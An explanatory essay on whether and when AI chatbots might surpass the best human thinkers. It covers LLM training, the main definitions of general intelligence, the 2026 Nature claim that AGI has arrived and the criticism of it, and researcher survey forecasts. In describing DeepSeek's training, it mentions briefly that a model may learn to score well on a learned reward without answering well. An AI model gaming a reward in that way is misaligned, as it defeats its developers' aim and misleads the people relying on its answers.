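# Forecasts that AI chatbots will surpass the best human thinkers, and what a paradigm shift in general intelligence would mean

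## What it would mean to surpass the best human thinkers

An AI chatbot is a computer program that responds in ordinary language to the questions and requests people type. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, brought such programs to a wide public. Their abilities have since grown so quickly that some researchers, forecasters and philosophers expect them to outdo the best human thinkers, even in philosophy and other abstract work where nobody can look up the right answer. Others expect progress to stall, or think that outdoing the best human thinkers will take a different kind of AI.

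The prediction is hard to assess because people who make it mean different things by it. A program can reason better than most adults and still do worse than a specialist. It can also answer questions that nearly every specialist gets wrong without ever having produced an idea that a field adopted. The way chatbots acquire their abilities partly explains this unevenness.

### How developers make a chatbot

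Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, made of simple numerical units joined by links of adjustable strength, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. For text, the network predicts how each passage continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet reliably answer questions.

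The next stage of training uses human feedback. People compare alternative answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model's weights to make the kind of answer people prefer more likely. This turns a text predictor into a usable conversational assistant. It also makes the training depend on the judgement of the people comparing answers, since they can only reward an argument whose merit they recognise.

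A further step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judge with an automatic check. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a detailed account of it. For each mathematics problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple program compared the final answers with the known one and gave each attempt a reward, and nobody marked the reasoning in between. The algorithm then scored attempt *i* against its siblings:

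$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) The mean is 0.25, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the moves in the right attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, the rewards give no direction, so the problems have to be hard but sometimes solvable. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, because it increasingly checked and revised its steps. The model is old for the field, but the method is still in use.

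Finally, developers use extra computation when the user asks a question. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and it may use other software, such as a calculator or a program that checks proofs. Several copies can work on a problem together and criticise one another's drafts.

The automatic check works well when there is a right answer to check against. For other requests, DeepSeek-AI trained a second model to predict which of two answers a user would prefer, using 66,000 pairs judged by another language model. The team used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because with longer use the model being trained may find ways to score well without answering well. They conclude that a dependable reward is hard to construct for some tasks, such as writing.

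In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei generalizes this into a rule that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. A school mathematics problem with an answer key has at least the first four. A philosophical essay arguably has none, and Wei observes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that researchers have proposed. But he also notes that a benchmark that is hard to verify has difficulty becoming popular in the first place. The record of solved benchmarks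 therefore supports the half of his rule that concerns easy checking, but provides little evidence about tasks like philosophy.

Skills a model learns on checkable problems might still carry over to other work. DeepSeek's own figures offer a little evidence on this. One round of reasoning-focused training raised the model's score on the mathematics examination from 59% to 74%. On two tests of how well people like the answers, its score rose slightly on one, from 50.1 to 55.8, and fell slightly on the other, from 77.0 to 73.2. These results come from one model from early 2025, and how much people like an answer is a poor measure of its intellectual quality. Researchers have since tried to extend the method to general domains. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes one such attempt and notes that earlier ones mostly used another language model as the judge.

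### Four human yardsticks

"Better than humans" can mean better than the typical person, the typical professional, the best individual in a field, or all the experts in it together, and these standards are very far apart.

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with general intelligence at human level, set the standard near the ability of a typical person. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems against a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms in each of ten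 mental faculties. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because a practical sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability. In a sample of 1,000 adults, for example, only ten people are above the 99th percentile, and there is no reason to expect a leading philosopher among them.

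The typical professional is a higher bar within each occupation. In a study of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, last updated in 2016, Luke Muehlhauser suggested one version of this bar, a machine that performs at least as well as the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the official United States list. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises a well-known scale by Morris and colleagues, which has steps at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. Even a machine at the 99th percentile of a profession with 10,000 members would be behind 100 people, and they are the ones a phrase like "the best philosophers" brings to mind.

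Machines have already beaten some of the best human players at games. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Chess has rules, results and a rating list that make it possible to identify the best players. Comparing a machine with the best philosophers is harder because their reputations differ between schools and decades, so people would disagree about who the best are.

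Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for systems that outperform whole communities of experts, not just individuals, on virtually every kind of task. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because better tools make people better thinkers, so a human standard that included the latest AI would rise as AI improved. The same problem affects comparisons with individuals, because comparing AI with a philosopher who may consult a chatbot is a different test from comparing it with one who may not.

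On this scale, "surpassing the best human thinkers" lies well above AGI and well below ASI. It also doesn't require general ability, since a system could be the world's best philosopher and still fail at running an office.

### Three kinds of performance

The yardsticks define which people AI has to outperform, but not at which tasks. Those tasks vary widely, even in mathematics, where AI has advanced furthest.

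Answering set questions is the easiest to measure, because someone already has the answer. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) discusses FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems whose hardest tier he helped write. Every answer in that tier is a single exact number, so no one has to read a proof. The best systems scored about 10% in October 2025 and about 90% by the following summer. He concludes that AI can now solve the generic research problem nine times out of ten, provided that the problem is well defined.

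Publishable work is harder to certify. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that an accepted proof may be enough for a benchmark item, while an original research claim also needs people to examine its novelty, attribution and mathematical significance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) judges many recent AI results worthy of top journals "if correct", which an answer key cannot establish. The organisers of FrontierMath have also collected 49 problems that nobody had solved. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of them, and humans working with AI had solved another five. Ten out of 49 is far below 90%, which is a reason to be careful with Yang-Hui He's conclusion, but it doesn't show that AI is worse than mathematicians, who had previously solved none of these problems.

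Changing how a field thinks is a different task, because it includes deciding which questions to ask. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues half-jokingly proposed a "Birch Test" for machine discovery, named after Bryan Birch, who used an early computer with Peter Swinnerton-Dyer to find a major conjecture in number theory that is still open. To pass, an AI must produce a conjecture without human steering, in a form that people can state and understand, and it must be hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. In He's judgement, no major conjecture has passed. Passing would still fall short of transforming mathematics, so the test is a minimum standard.

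Philosophy has counterparts to all of these. A student answers an exam question on theories of knowledge, a lecturer publishes a paper on them, and Edmund Gettier's three-page paper of 1963 persuaded most of his colleagues that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Doing well on the exam is weak evidence that a person could do what Gettier did, and the same is presumably true of a machine.

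### Two meanings of "paradigm shift"

AI researchers usually use "new paradigm" to mean a new way of building AI. The standard example is the transformer, a network design from 2017 that uses an "attention" mechanism to weigh how much each part of the input matters for interpreting the others. Earlier language systems mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. Nearly all of today's LLMs are transformers. Genewein and colleagues distinguish such changes from what they call evolutions of the current method, such as giving a model longer memory or letting it keep learning after release. They regard true shifts as almost impossible to forecast.

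The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it to mean a field's replacement of its basic concepts and standards. The usual example is relativity. In Einstein's theory, unlike Newton's, whether two events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving, so physicists had to rethink what they meant by time.

A paradigm shift in how AI is built could happen without AI causing one in science, and vice versa. Engineers might replace the transformer with an architecture that is cheaper to run but produces no original ideas. No one has proved that an LLM of the present type couldn't propose a theory as revolutionary as relativity.

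### How to read a forecast

A forecast gives the probability of an event, often by a certain date. People frequently report only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, "median" can also mean the middle answer. Muehlhauser reports a survey of the hundred most cited living AI scientists that Müller and Bostrom published in 2014. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. The middle answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070, so 2050 is a median in both senses. No such machine existed by the end of 2024, but this does not refute the forecast, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

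Quartiles show how unsure a forecaster is, which a median alone does not. If someone's lower quartile is 2031, their median 2038 and their upper quartile 2060, they see a one in four chance that the event comes before 2031 and a one in four chance that it comes after 2060 or never. Muehlhauser gave a wider range, estimating with 70% confidence that human-level machines would arrive in 10 to 120 years.

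Some forecasts are conditional. Experts in the 2014 survey were asked to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the years they gave don't account for the chance of a war or a collapse. Conditions like this can change a forecast a good deal. For example, if someone gives general AI a 70% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 if it does arrive this century, their overall probability for 2045 is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

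Muehlhauser shows that a forecast's date can depend heavily on its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the forecast came true. His own definition allows the machine six months of training for each job and a cost of up to 10,000 times a human's. A forecaster interested in unemployment might instead ask when machines will be able to do 70% of occupations at human cost. One worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require skill at the 90th percentile at any price. The same forecaster could reasonably give dates decades apart for these definitions. Muehlhauser complains that the forecasts of his time seldom defined their target so precisely, which left him unsure how to combine them.

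On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if an event occurs. A price of 30 cents then corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. The price tracks probability less closely when there are few traders, when they bet play money, or when a bet would lock up real money for years. Traders also bet on how the judge will apply the criteria, and when a question is vaguely worded, predicting the ruling can be quite different from predicting the event.

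Take the sentence "AI beats the best philosophers by 2030". Here are some of the claims that it could express.

| Reading | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot scores higher than any living philosopher on a fixed set of philosophy questions | An agreed answer key, and eminent philosophers willing to sit the test |
| Expert readers prefer a chatbot's essays to those of leading philosophers | A blind comparison, and agreement on who counts as an expert reader |
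| Top journals accept more papers by one AI system than by any human author | Editors' decisions, and proof that no human steered the work |
| Philosophers reorganise a debate around an idea that came from an AI | The later literature, probably over decades |
| An AI makes more progress on free will than the whole profession has | Nobody has an accepted procedure |

A forecaster could put the first of these at 90% and the last at 2% without contradiction. "AI" is also ambiguous, since it might mean a product on public sale or an unreleased system with a thousand copies and a month to think. "By 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, and a year matters enough in this field that forecasters should specify which they mean.

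## The claim that AI already has human-level general intelligence

Some researchers think forecasts of human-level AI are out of date because it already exists. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 with the subtitle "The evidence is clear."

The four authors argue that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual knows everything or can do every intellectual task, yet hardly anyone concludes that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, it requires enough breadth and enough depth. Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California San Diego, explains breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth as strong performance within them. The four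 authors also deny that an intelligent system has to work like a human brain or outdo humans. They don't draw an exact line between systems that have general intelligence and those that lack it, but they think we can still recognise clear cases, such as a person who has it or a pocket calculator that doesn't.

The rest of the argument concerns evidence. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

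- **Turing-test tier:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert tier:** gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman tier:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They hold that the leading models meet the first two. The lowest tier is named after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 testing whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation. Johnson reports that in March 2025 another group at the university found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

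The comment treats the superhuman tier as unmet, so it doesn't claim that AI surpasses the best human thinkers. A reader responding to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on a widely read philosophy blog, similarly argued that someone could reasonably set the bar at peak human intelligence, and that AI is not there. The expert tier does include something no individual can match, PhD-level work in many fields at once. A model might therefore have more breadth than any human but less depth than the leaders of each field. Olympiad problems and most PhD-level test questions have known answers, so success on them is weak evidence of original work.

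The comment's starting definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", has a further difficulty. Readers quote it in the discussion of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, another philosophy blog. If the definition covers every task that some human can do, no individual qualifies. If it covers the tasks an ordinary human can do, individuals qualify, but those tasks include learning a new job over several weeks and steering a bicycle through traffic. One reader, Daniel Story, noticed that the authors dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric although they define general intelligence by reference to humans. He says a disembodied alien might be very intelligent and still fail the definition.

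### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns the inference from behaviour to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on the Daily Nous post, imagines a look-up table that holds a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks we can infer intelligence from another person's behaviour because we know that a human brain produced it, much as we trust that fruit in a grocer's shop grew on a tree until we learn that someone is selling imitations. We have no such knowledge about a computer. Maudlin told another reader that no output could be good enough to change his mind.

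His point is good, but it is about the word "intelligent", so it has little bearing on whether AI will outdo the best thinkers. If a look-up table contained a correct and original theory of free will, philosophers would want to read it whether or not they considered the table intelligent.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that the comment treats people and language models as two black boxes, when only the human mind is one. He argues that engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, which explains their behaviour without assuming that they understand anything. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism can't explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since a machine's behaviour always comes from the mechanism its makers gave it. Knowing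 the mechanism in outline also isn't enough to predict which abilities it will produce. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that developers train systems on benchmarks or closely similar material, so high scores may not carry over to even slightly different situations. Their most specific evidence is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident classifications, even if the material flagged the uncertainty.

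That difference is real, and it matters for philosophy, where much of the skill is knowing how much an argument establishes. But the evidence for it comes from a study published in 2025, which doesn't cover later models. Two of the economic studies they cite, on how much work AI can automate, date from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

Other critics argue that chatbots lack specific abilities that general intelligence requires. Chen and colleagues answer each objection, with mixed success.

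**Goals of its own.** Will Conner, another Daily Nous reader, suggests that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The authors compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked and would still count as intelligent if its answers were accurate. Conner thinks this comparison just asserts the point in dispute. The lack of such goals matters especially for outdoing the best thinkers at raising new questions. An oracle could answer every question philosophers put to it without ever raising the one Gettier raised about knowledge.

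In response to the objection that AI lacks a body, the paper cites Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life communicated through text and synthesised speech. Conner replies that Hawking still had a body and acted in the world, and that critics are referring to the ability to learn from feedback rather than having limbs.

**An understanding of the world.** The authors set a low bar for having a model of the world. A system only has to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan objects that they ignore John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

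**Reliability.** Language models sometimes hallucinate, or make up facts. The authors answer that humans have false memories and biases too. One reader replied that a philosophy professor can usually say where their knowledge is limited, whereas a chatbot's errors come without warning. The reader predicted that the professor's warnings would match their actual mistakes, which would be straightforward to test.

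**Originality.** A common complaint is that language models only interpolate, meaning they fill in the space between examples they have seen. One Leiter Reports reader can imagine a model writing a Beatles song in the style of Webern, but not writing "Eleanor Rigby". Another replied that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply. A text has so many features that almost any new text lies outside the range of the examples, so nearly everything a model writes counts as extrapolation by the usual definition. If so, the complaint needs a better account of originality.

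The most sweeping objection is that machines can never have general intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that creating it would require modeling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. This argument works only if a machine must model such systems to match what people do. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without a model of his mind, and Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence has to follow the human design.

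A final objection is that the question is ambiguous. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Researchers have tried to fix this by defining general intelligence precisely enough to measure it.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

AGI has no agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many of the proposed definitions come from the companies that sell AI, which makes agreement less likely. *A Definition of AGI* mentions a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, and points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

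The most ambitious mathematical definition is much older than ChatGPT. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. It can be a program, or a person pressing keys.
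- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
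- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Every additional bit of complexity halves it.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. One head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. If we scale the rewards so that a player who is always right collects 1 in total, a player who always guesses one head can expect 0.5, and one who always guesses two can expect 0.25. A player's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over every possible game, puzzle and task.

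The weights favor simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although one polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want agents that bet on simplicity to do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

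A machine can beat the best human at a task without having much general intelligence. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but its universal intelligence is very low because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They also note that if the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reworked it.

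The formula could in principle settle whether an AI surpasses any given human, since it scores both on the same scale, but nobody can calculate the scores because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes an environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how a human would score. Because the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they wonder whether some learning programs might do comparatively well.

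The weights cause another problem for anyone interested in outstanding thinkers. Suppose machine A earns the full reward of 1 in an environment of 100 bits, where machine B earns nothing. This adds about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to A's score. If B earns just 0.001 more than A in a single environment of 10 bits, B gains about one millionth. That is far more than A gained, so B scores higher if they tie everywhere else. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and an environment that captured the practice of philosophy would need vastly more. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the general point that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

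The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language alters each length by no more than a fixed number of bits, but making one environment's description 50 bits shorter would raise its weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that this kind of intelligence, which Hutter helped to propose, is "entirely subjective".

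### Chollet's efficiency at learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is only the product of intelligence. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge, so high skill doesn't show that the system can cope with something new. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far it had to generalise.

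Two people learn an unfamiliar board game. After ten practice games, one wins 70% of her matches and the other wins 50%. If they started with the same knowledge, and the first player also does better at other unfamiliar games after equal practice, she is more intelligent than the second. A program that wins 90% after ten million practice games is more skilled than either of them but may be less intelligent.

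Chollet's definition of intelligence directly conflicts with the *Nature* comment on whether learning efficiency matters. Critics object that a child learns a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply in the comment that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent if the two began with the same knowledge and practised equally each year. A reader at Leiter Reports similarly objected that AI has data, memory and energy that no human has. He compared calling its results intelligence to firing a projectile from a cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight.

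*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right, and it is also why we can't use Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning to judge whether AI surpasses the best human thinkers. That prediction is mostly about results. A system could learn less efficiently than any leading philosopher and still might write better essays, because it had read more than a person could in a thousand lifetimes. Efficiency would matter again if philosophy required ideas unlike anything the system had read, because it would have little to practise on. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark tries to test this kind of efficiency with unfamiliar puzzles.

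### The general factor g

Psychologists have a long-established meaning for "general intelligence". In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, g, to explain this. Modern researchers calculate g as the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40–60%. Researchers still disagree about whether g is a cause inside the head or only a convenient summary.

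Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the same calculation to language models, treating each model as a test-taker. The score of model *m* is

$$G(m) = \sum_{j} z_{mj}\, v_j$$

where $z_{mj}$ is how many standard deviations the model lies above or below the average on test *j*, and $v_j$ is the weight of that test. The weights come out of the correlations between tests, so nobody has to decide which ability matters most. For 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. The five weights lay between 0.44 and 0.46, so *G* is almost a plain average.

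This pattern may have more ordinary explanations than stronger general intelligence than humans have. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, and later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which by itself makes the scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores, but they preferred to speak of achievement rather than intelligence.

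Krakauer also finds that the factor has weakened. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released in the following months, and 64% among those released since September 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised while scores rise overall, but acknowledges that the last group, with only four models, is too small to confirm this.

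None of this can rank an AI against a human. Krakauer's scale runs from 0 for Llama 2, which did worst of the 19 models, to 100 for OpenAI's o1-preview, which did best. To include people, researchers would have to give them the same tests, and people's abilities might not vary together in the way the models' do. Even among people, g captures only what many tests have in common, and a great philosopher may owe more to an ability that only some of the tests measure, or that none do.

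### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, takes its list of abilities from the same psychological tradition. It divides the mind of a well-educated adult into ten broad abilities and gives each up to 10 points, so that 100% means AGI. The authors gave these scores to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

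| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. The long-term memory tests include recalling a story the user told the system the day before, and the reasoning tests include planning a trip around flight connections. The authors warn that products can hide gaps in these abilities. A chatbot that rereads a huge record of past conversations may seem to remember them, but this takes a lot of computing power and fails when a task takes weeks.

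Chen and colleagues declared AGI achieved only a few months later. The disagreement is partly about what a missing ability means. David Duffy, one of the Daily Nous readers, likens language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories. He doesn't think such a condition deprives a person of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* sets a more demanding standard. It concedes that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient adult who has mastered everything on the list, so many people would fall short of it. A blind philosopher, for example, would lose most of the ten points for visual processing.

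The score also has a ceiling, since even 100% would show only that an AI had reached the level of a very capable adult, not that of the best human thinkers. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, for which the sample questions go up to calculus. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, would get the same ten points. The list covers philosophy only through general abilities such as reasoning and writing.

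### How the choice of weights decides the winner

*A Definition of AGI* weights all abilities equally to emphasise breadth, but acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. If we cared only about a thinker who works in writing, we might leave out sight, hearing and speed. GPT-5 would then score 44 of 70 points, or 63% instead of 57%.

That change is modest, but in a close comparison the weights can decide who wins. Here are invented scores for one AI and one human on three abilities:

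| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Average with equal weights | Average if the third counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 95 | 40 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Human | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

With equal weights, the AI leads narrowly. With the same scores, the human leads by 7.5 points if the third ability counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. The human takes the lead once the third ability's weight passes 36%, which is just above its equal share of 33%.

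Averaging the scores is also a choice, and it lets a strength make up for a weakness. If we instead multiply the three scores and take the cube root, a low score pulls the result down more, and the human wins even with equal weights, by 74.9 to 71.2. If we count only the worst ability, the human wins by 70 to 40. *A Definition of AGI* leans towards this view when it compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. It therefore recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

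If an AI scores higher than a person on every ability, it comes out ahead however we weigh the abilities. A claim about a single field does not require weighing mathematics against memory, but it still requires weighing different qualities within that field. To call an AI a better philosopher than anyone alive, for example, we would have to decide how much originality counts against rigour, or range against depth.

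### Moving goalposts

Many people who work on AI complain that the standard for intelligence rises whenever a machine reaches it. *A Definition of AGI* calls the term a "constantly moving goalpost" whose criteria have shifted as machines mastered tasks, from mathematics to art, that once seemed to require a human intellect. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues partly blame commercial pressure, since industry leaders ask for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual human.

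Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people who say AGI has arrived have weakened the term until high benchmark scores are enough to qualify. In their account, AGI originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones, and they cite Legg and Hutter as an example of this meaning. The citation is only partly fair. Legg and Hutter did require wide-ranging ability, but their definition depends only on what an agent achieves, not on how it works inside. It therefore doesn't support the further argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that good behaviour is insufficient without the right underlying process.

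The usual defence against the charge is that the early tests were poor proxies for intelligence. People took chess as a sign of intelligence because the humans who played it well could also do many other things. When a machine played well and could do nothing else, people could sensibly conclude, without any prejudice against machines, that chess had been a bad test. The same defence works fairly well for the Turing test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall that the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by exploiting superficial cues and the judges' gullibility. Maudlin says that critics raised the look-up table objection from the beginning, long before any machine came close to passing.

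But the defence gets weaker each time someone uses it, especially if the new requirement appears only after a machine has met the old one. A computer-vision engineer in the Leiter Reports discussion suspects that language models are near their limits and can't truly extrapolate. He also admits that they already do things he would have assumed, when he entered the field, required human intelligence, and he no longer trusts his own predictions.

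A new standard is more credible if its supporters state it in advance, apply it to people as well, and explain what the old one missed. Chollet's does fairly well, since he published it in 2019, before ChatGPT, and based it on a general account of what measuring skill leaves out. Vannacci's does badly, because it exempts humans and no machine could meet it. *A Definition of AGI* names its tasks in advance but lets evaluators use the best tests available at the time, so the difficulty could still rise. Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier also sets a standard for the next level in advance, but they would need to specify who decides whether a breakthrough is revolutionary and how long to wait before deciding.

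## Surveys and community forecasts for general AI

Forecasters have used very different thresholds for general AI. Their dates range from 2027 to nearly the end of the century, and much of that spread comes from the wording of the questions.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on methodology. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. Under its definition, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers."

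AI Impacts published the newest round of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. As a group, they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The year for that 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 or 2060 in 2022 (AI Impacts' own publications differ by a year) and 2047 in 2023. The forecast wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

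*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues without disruption.

A group's forecast date can be earlier than most of its members expect. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. In 2016, AI Impacts averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 at 90%, 45% and 15%. The average is 50%, so 2042 becomes the group's date, although two of the three think the event probably won't have happened by then.

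The question format also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance will reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. Respondents given fixed years forecast later dates.

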